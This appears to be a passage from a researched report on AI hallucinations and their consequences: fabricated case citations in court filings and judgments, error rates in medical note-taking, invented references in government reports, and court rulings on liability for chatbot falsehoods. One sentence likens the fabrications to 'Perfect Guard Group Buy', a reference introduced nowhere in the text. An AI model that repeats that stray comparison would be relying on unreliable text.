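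New cases appear to be falling, but the database's counts for recent quarters are incomplete because many decisions enter it weeks or months after a judge issues them. It lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. On 17 May it listed 1,455 cases in total. It now lists about 1,630 from before that date, assuming the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, so about 175 were missing at the time. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 for 4 June, which implies nearly the same gap.

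Courts issued 5.0 decisions a day in the first half of the year, but only 3.4 a day have been recorded since July. If 175 recent decisions are missing today as well, the rate since July is about 4.6 a day, so most of the apparent decline could be due to a delay in recording.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Up to late 2025, the evidence on models was mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 of the case citations they produced. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Models released in 2026 may do better.

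The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right as a share of all litigation, but the database includes only cases that courts caught and wrote about.

Other trackers define cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 cases in the United Kingdom by October, including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that covers only England and Wales in 2026 but includes problems other than fabrication. In one case from the Bureau's count, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot turn a mother's interviews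 into the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

### Who filed them and what was invented

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's US entries on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest were mostly experts, judges and prosecutors. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

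People without a lawyer often have no access to commercial legal databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. In a 2023 British tax appeal, a woman submitted summaries of nine tribunal decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. None of the decisions was genuine. When the tribunal told her it could not find them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied full copies and that the judgments were on public websites she had not known about.

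Most entries don't identify the software. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of these, Claude in 14, and products sold specifically to lawyers in 30 to 40. These counts are weak evidence of which tool is safest, since they depend on how many lawyers use each one and who admits to it. They do confirm that errors from specialist legal tools, which also hallucinated in the Stanford tests, have reached real filings.

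Invented citations are the most common problem, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which examined incidents up to December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent. The Princeton researchers add two kinds that are easier to overlook: a real case name attached to another case's reference number, and a correct case cited with the wrong page number. In one filing, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule about defamation that the decision doesn't contain.

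### The largest sanctions

In Vaquill's count, the largest penalty against US lawyers is $110,204, in a dispute between siblings over an Oregon winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. When the other side pointed this out, the lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled the argument without explanation, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. A second lawyer had to pay about $14,000, although he said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs.

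Other large penalties include a Florida award of more than $85,000 in legal fees, described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, and a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Penalties this large are unusual. ComplexDiscovery put US sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, about 96% of which came from the Oregon case and the Sixth Circuit fine. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction, while many of the others are warnings.

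A client can lose much more than the lawyer pays. The Oregon judge dismissed the $12 million winery claim and barred the client from bringing it again. The client may have been at fault too, because the judge noted unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that a New York judge also ended a case in February 2026 because a lawyer kept answering requests to correct his filings with more fake citations.

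How lawyers respond once the error is found strongly affects the penalty. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who noticed the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of the harm the fabrication did.

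### The High Court's ruling in Ayinde

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two unrelated cases. In the first, a homeless man challenged a London council's refusal to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, when it says only that they "may" do so.

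The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors" and offered no copies, and the man's solicitors sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. By then, the council had given the man somewhere to live.

The barrister denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court concluded that either she had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator. Nobody established where the five cases came from. Fake citations existed before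 chatbots, and an English barrister went to prison for one in the 2000s, so some entries in lists of AI cases may have another cause.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the others lacked the quotations attributed to them or didn't support the argument. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The court took this as a sign that the solicitor hadn't meant to deceive anyone, since an attempt to deceive that judge with it was bound to fail.

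The High Court also disagreed with a tax tribunal that had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, because it did not think this materially reduced the risk. Such an instruction can in fact help quite a lot, but it does not help with false answers that a model gives confidently. The court's main conclusion, that lawyers must check the output against an authoritative source, therefore still holds.

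State lawyers have since made the same mistake. In a case from autumn 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Judgments that contained fabrications

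A fabrication does more damage if a judge relies on it in a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), heard by the Court of Appeals of Georgia, a woman wanted to reopen her divorce because, she said, her husband had not made a proper effort to notify her. The trial judge had refused in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both earlier and appeared to have drafted the order. On appeal, the lawyer defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

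The woman had to appeal to get the order cancelled. The appeals court also directed the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. It made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

Judges' own staff have introduced fabrications too. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI in preparing faulty orders. Bloomberg Law (2025) reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, and a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used the search tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors, which included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and false quotations attributed to defendants. Wingate now requires a second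 review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions.

In the Mississippi case, Wingate had blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court lifted his injunction and ordered that another judge take over the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

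Courts differ on whether a judgment can stand if it contains invented citations. *South Africa* (Broughton, 2026) describes a Johannesburg dispute between parents over their children's schooling, in which an acting judge's ruling contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. Three appeal judges upheld the result because they thought it was correct anyway, and one of them referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers.

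India's Supreme Court took a stricter view in July 2026, when it overturned a tribunal's decision in a company's insolvency because the tribunal had relied on invented precedents (Thyagarajan, *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations*). It also held that judgments based on such precedents are void (Mittal, 2026, *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*). This gives judges and tribunals a stronger reason to check citations, but the parties have to start again, whereas the South African approach spares families another hearing when the outcome would be the same.

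### Error rates in medicine

For medicine, the best evidence comes from studies in which clinicians check AI output line by line. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompts and settings. Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and marked 191 (1.47%) as hallucinations. They rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also judged that 3.45% of the transcript sentences should have been covered in the notes but were left out.

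The average note had about 29 sentences, so at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one error if the errors were independent. This is close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found for commercial systems, although they defined failure differently. Several of the researchers on the 2025 study worked for Tortus, which sells note-taking software. The researchers reported that better prompts brought major errors below published rates for notes written by people.

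Other studies test whether a model will repeat a false detail planted in a case. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) used 300 cases written by doctors, each with one invented test, symptom or disease. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. Adding a warning about inaccurate information to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

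Those models are now old, and doctors seldom ask about diseases that don't exist. The test is more relevant when one program reads another's output. If a note-taking tool adds a false symptom to a patient's record, a second tool may base a diagnosis on it.

Transcription software can invent speech before the text reaches a language model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented more text when recordings had long pauses, which are common in aphasia. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one company had built a medical transcription tool on Whisper and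 deleted the original recordings, so doctors could not check the transcripts against them.

The study of Whisper used versions from 2023, but newer products still make errors. In May 2026, an audit in Ontario found that AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors had produced hallucinations and incorrect or incomplete information, according to a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation item reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations*. The errors, which came to light during the province's purchasing process, don't show whether any patients were harmed.

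### Documented harm to patients

Very few published reports link an injury to a language model's output, and even those can be hard to interpret. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital.

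The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, which can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, but is dangerous in food. The man may therefore have received a correct answer that he wrongly applied to food. The case shows that chatbot advice can contribute to serious harm, but it isn't a clear example of fabrication.

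The lack of reports is weak evidence that fabrications rarely hurt patients. Once a doctor signs a note, a false sentence in it looks like the doctor's own mistake. A patient who gets the wrong drug months later has little chance of tracing it to that sentence, and medicine has no equivalent of Charlotin's database. To measure harm properly, hospitals would have to keep the recordings, compare samples of them with the notes, and track what happened to the patients.

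### Official reports and decisions

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the review also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

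Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee because of the fabrications. A corrected version of the report dropped 14 of the 141 references and disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, though Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed, and there is no sign that the fabrications altered the advice. But the fabrications made the advice harder to trust, because readers could no longer assume that anyone had read the sources behind it.

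In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft policy on artificial intelligence after the news site News24 found that its reference list included articles that did not exist. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Because the draft was still open for public comment, no one had yet acted on it, and the main effects were delay and embarrassment for the government.

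Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reports that the consulting firm KPMG also published a report about AI that was full of hallucinations. The article cites GPTZero's warning about invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from concern about such citations.

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in Britain gave advice that led to a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match in Birmingham. The force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The chief constable first told members of Parliament that the error came from an ordinary web search, then wrote in January 2026 that it came from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired soon afterwards. The police had given other reasons for the ban, some of them also inaccurate, so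 the invented match may not have changed the outcome.

### Who relied on the invention and who found it

In each case below, someone put their name on a document because they trusted a person or tool that had helped produce it.

| Case | Who passed it on unchecked | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | The claimant's lawyers, trusting ChatGPT | The airline's lawyers |
| *Ayinde* | A law centre, trusting its barrister | The council's solicitor |
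| Qatar National Bank | A solicitor, trusting his client | The judge and a court assistant |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | A trial judge, apparently trusting a lawyer's draft | The wife's side, on appeal |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte and the department | A university academic |
| South Africa's draft policy | The communications ministry | Journalists |

The law centre in *Ayinde* said it had never been its practice to check a barrister's citations, and that it had not occurred to anyone there that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. Trusting citations was reasonable for most of the centre's history, because a barrister would normally have read a case before citing it. A citation is now weaker evidence that a case is real, because a language model can produce one without anyone having read the case.

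Like "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the inventions were convincing because the model had learned the form from many examples. The fake cases had plausible parties, courts and dates, and some had real judges or real reference numbers. Deloitte cited a nonexistent book under a real professor's name. Such details make a reader less likely to check, but they also make the fabrication easier to expose, because the reference number leads to a different case and the professor knows she didn't write the book.

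Most people who found the fabrications did so by looking for the cited source. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that opposing lawyers often find fake cases, and judges sometimes do. It describes a Texas brief in which the only real case was one the other side had supplied.

This way of finding errors works best for sources that don't exist. In the Qatar National Bank case, 27 of the 45 citations were to real cases, which a simple search would have found. Someone had to read those cases to discover that many did not contain the quotations or support the argument. Courts and journalists have probably missed many more errors in citing real cases than invented cases, so the published counts mostly reflect the fabrications that are easiest to catch.

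## Who is legally responsible for a fabricated output?

A person or organisation that presents a fabricated output to others, such as a lawyer filing a brief or a clinic running a chatbot, is usually legally responsible for it. Courts disagree more about the liability of providers, the companies that build the models. A Georgia court cleared OpenAI of defamation in 2025, while a Munich court held Google liable for false AI Overviews in 2026.

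The legal test depends on the harm, so a provider can be liable for one fabrication and not for another. A customer who loses money by trusting a false answer can sue for misrepresentation, and someone falsely accused of a crime can sue for defamation. A patient injured by defective software may have a product liability claim.

### Chatbots on company websites

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page stating the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

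In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation by the airline's chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue statement made without reasonable care, and a customer who reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

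The chatbot in this decision may not have been a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The airline also cited its contract terms without supplying them, so the tribunal never decided whether suitable terms would have protected the airline.

In a German case from May 2026, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot hallucinated that the clinic's two directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic for misleading the public, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered it to stop.

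The clinic argued that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false qualifications. The court held the clinic responsible for its contractor and treated the chatbot as a tool under the clinic's control. After the complaint, the clinic had added an instruction to answer questions about qualifications neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court reasoned that the clinic could have added both before launch, since patients were bound to ask such questions.

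A word filter works for one predictable question but would not stop the chatbot from inventing a price or a success rate. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the case was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same rules to a chatbot's statements as to those on an ordinary web page.

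### Defamation claims in the United States

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, then invented the accusation after further prompts. The journalist found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

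The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three separate reasons. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because the journalist knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings. Another was that Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

The remaining reason was that Walters had not shown fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He would also have lost under the easier test of negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently (Dori, 2025, *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI*).

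*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the claim was too weak for the ruling to give much guidance. That seems right, since the case would be very different if the claimant had suffered real losses and a reader had believed the accusation.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be such a claimant. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The state had never sued it. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in January that Google had waited too long to try to move the case out of the state court. If Wolf River proves that customers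 believed the statement and left because of it, Google will lose two of the three defences that worked for OpenAI, though it could still argue that it took reasonable care.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over its earlier chatbot, Bard. According to Claims Journal (2026), he alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and offered arguments for executing him. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone who saw or believed the statements and had not shown actual malice. The Delaware Superior Court refused in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), so the claim can proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether Google defamed him. Starbuck also sued Meta in April 2025. They settled that August, so the case produced no ruling that others could use, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

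Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally gives websites immunity for content that other people provide. That immunity is doubtful for a provider whose model writes an accusation that no person made.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich case began with a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. It also falsely linked the publisher to dubious companies. The first source the AI Overview cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

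Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for the pages it links to only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it cannot check the whole web. The court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because Google's system had written new text with claims that appeared in none of the sources, and Google could have compared the text with those sources. The court also noted that links alone are enough for people to search the web.

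The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The cited pages did not contain the accusation, so an order against their writers would have achieved nothing. This argument applies to any fabrication about a person or company, because a fabrication has no earlier author.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim order to stop, not an award of damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice.

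Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on this approach. In 2025, a Hamburg court applied similar rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The same year, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could make Google liable, but it dismissed the claim because the disputed summary was not false (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*).

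A Berlin court, however, ruled on 1 June 2026 that Google was not itself using a company's trademarks when its AI answers named the company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. The answers had largely repeated the ordinary search results, with a link for each statement. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, but SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that both courts looked at whether the text resembled search results or an independent statement. On that reading, hallucination makes Google more likely to be liable, because a claim found in no source cannot be treated as a search result.

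### Does it matter if hallucination is unavoidable?

Providers can argue that negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. The judge replied that knowing a mistake is possible does not make a publisher negligent. Otherwise, OpenAI would be liable for every false output, whatever care it took.

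A practical argument for the same view is that making the provider pay for an error no precaution could have prevented would not make the model safer. Liability might lead the provider to raise prices or withdraw the product, which would harm people who have no better source of help, such as some of the tenants facing eviction in the earlier example.

Claimants can answer that a known defect makes the harm foreseeable. The Hamm court held that the clinic should have realised its chatbot might hallucinate about the directors' qualifications. A company that cannot remove a defect can still restrict what the product does, check its output or warn the people who use it. Even where none of these steps would have helped, there is a case for strict liability, or liability without fault. The provider chose to release the model, earns money from it and can spread the cost of errors over all its customers,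 while a person falsely accused in the output may never have used the model.

Developers can prevent some wrong answers fairly cheaply by training the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but errors the model makes consistently are much harder to catch. Both sides tend to overlook this difference and treat hallucination as a single defect that a provider either can or cannot remove. Courts would do better to ask which precautions could have prevented a particular error and what they would have cost.

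In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence: someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about named people each year, and one answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation that does €1,000 of harm. The expected harm is €100,000 a year, or 10 cents per answer, so a check that catches half of these accusations prevents 5 cents of harm per answer. Under Hand's test, omitting the check is negligent if it costs 2 cents per answer to run and withholds correct answers worth another cent, but not if it costs 6 cents to run.

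Walters offered no evidence of this kind, but a future claimant could. One example is the consistency check that removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The claimant would still have to show that the check would have caught the false statement at issue and that it would have been practical in an ordinary chatbot.

Comparing a provider with the rest of the industry sets a less demanding standard. The Georgia court gave weight to expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets its own standard. If every provider trained its models to guess, each could truthfully claim to be no worse than the others. American courts don't have to accept that defence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though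 carrying them was not yet customary.

Liability therefore remains an open question even if some hallucination is unavoidable. Arguing that errors are unavoidable helps a provider most when the question was unusual and no reasonable check would have caught the false answer. The same argument does very little for a deployer if the question was predictable and a simple restriction would have prevented the error.

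### Do disclaimers shift responsibility?

A warning helped OpenAI against Walters because the only reader had seen and understood it. AEI, an American think tank, argues that this outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. But Goldman's blog observes that defamation claims over AI output would be pointless if a general warning were always enough. A company could then avoid liability by posting a notice, without making its model any more accurate.

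German courts have given little weight to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The Hamm court thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and remarked that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links, but the court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline.

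The Munich court also noted that the disputed overviews didn't mention that they could be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google somewhat. It probably wouldn't have been decisive, because the court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

A user can accept the risk of errors by agreeing to the terms of service, but a person whom the model falsely accuses has not agreed to them. A warning can protect the company against that person only indirectly, by making readers less likely to believe the accusation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects this protection to weaken as people come to trust AI more. Tedone adds that a claimant like Walters would still struggle in England, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, which a false claim seen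 by one disbelieving reader would hardly cause.

The experiments on human review give another reason to discount general warnings. A notice that the system "can make mistakes" applies equally to true and false answers, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. Physicians did better when they saw a separate reliability rating for each recommendation. A court that wanted disclaimers to reduce harm could give more weight to warnings about a particular answer than to a general notice.

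### False statements as personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another legal route for individuals, though not for companies such as the Munich publishers. It requires personal data to be accurate, and anyone who handles such data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

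The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The second concerned a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children (Li, Yi and Chen, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2025).

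The GDPR was written with databases in mind, where an organisation can find and correct a wrong entry. A model that invents a person's birthday has no such entry, and training it to abstain would stop the false statement without supplying the correct date. Regulators therefore have to decide whether abstention satisfies the duty of accuracy, and whether a provider must prevent false statements about everyone or act only when someone complains. Acting only on complaints is much cheaper for providers, but it does nothing for people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them.

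Several regulators treat the accuracy principle as a way to reduce hallucination. Sweden's authority, for example, points to retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. Li and colleagues warn against making accuracy the main goal of regulation, because people may be less critical of a more accurate model. The studies of reviewers partly support this concern, but it justifies regulating how people use the output as well, not tolerating more false statements.

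### Duties set in advance

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to state that level in the instructions. High-risk uses include helping judges research the law and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone asks it a legal question. The Act sets no maximum error rate. This is sensible because the tolerable rate varies so much with the task, but it leaves providers unsure what counts as appropriate.

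The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act is also of limited use to victims. The Munich court found that someone in the publishers' position can only complain to a supervisory authority under the Act.

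The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, and the directive's preamble states that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

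The directive also limits a provider's ability to defend itself by arguing that hallucination is inherent to language models. It allows a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would rarely apply because hallucination is among the best-known faults of language models. The provider would have to argue instead that a model with occasional errors is as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

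However, the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial or reputational losses, so neither Moffatt nor the Munich publishers could have used it. The preamble also states that information is not a product. If a chatbot invents a dangerous dose and a patient takes it, courts will have to decide whether the harm came from a defective program, as the patient's lawyers will argue, or from false information, as the provider's lawyers will argue.

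Whoever signs a court filing is responsible for checking it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long required lawyers and people representing themselves to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before filing. *Ayinde* confirmed a similar duty for English lawyers. Courts therefore don't need a special AI rule to penalise a lawyer for citing an invented case, although some judges have also required lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

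Medical regulation relies heavily on human review too. A 2016 US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The exemption relies on doctors actually doing so, and the experiments with physicians suggest that this is weak protection on its own. In England, NHS guidance from 2025 treats note-taking tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be medical devices.

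### Insurance

Insurers have started to treat AI errors as a separate risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business that renews its policy may therefore find that its chatbot's mistakes are no longer covered.

In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot was 95% accurate when the insurer assessed it and its accuracy later fell to 85%. If it remained 95% accurate, the business itself would bear the cost of the known 5% error rate.
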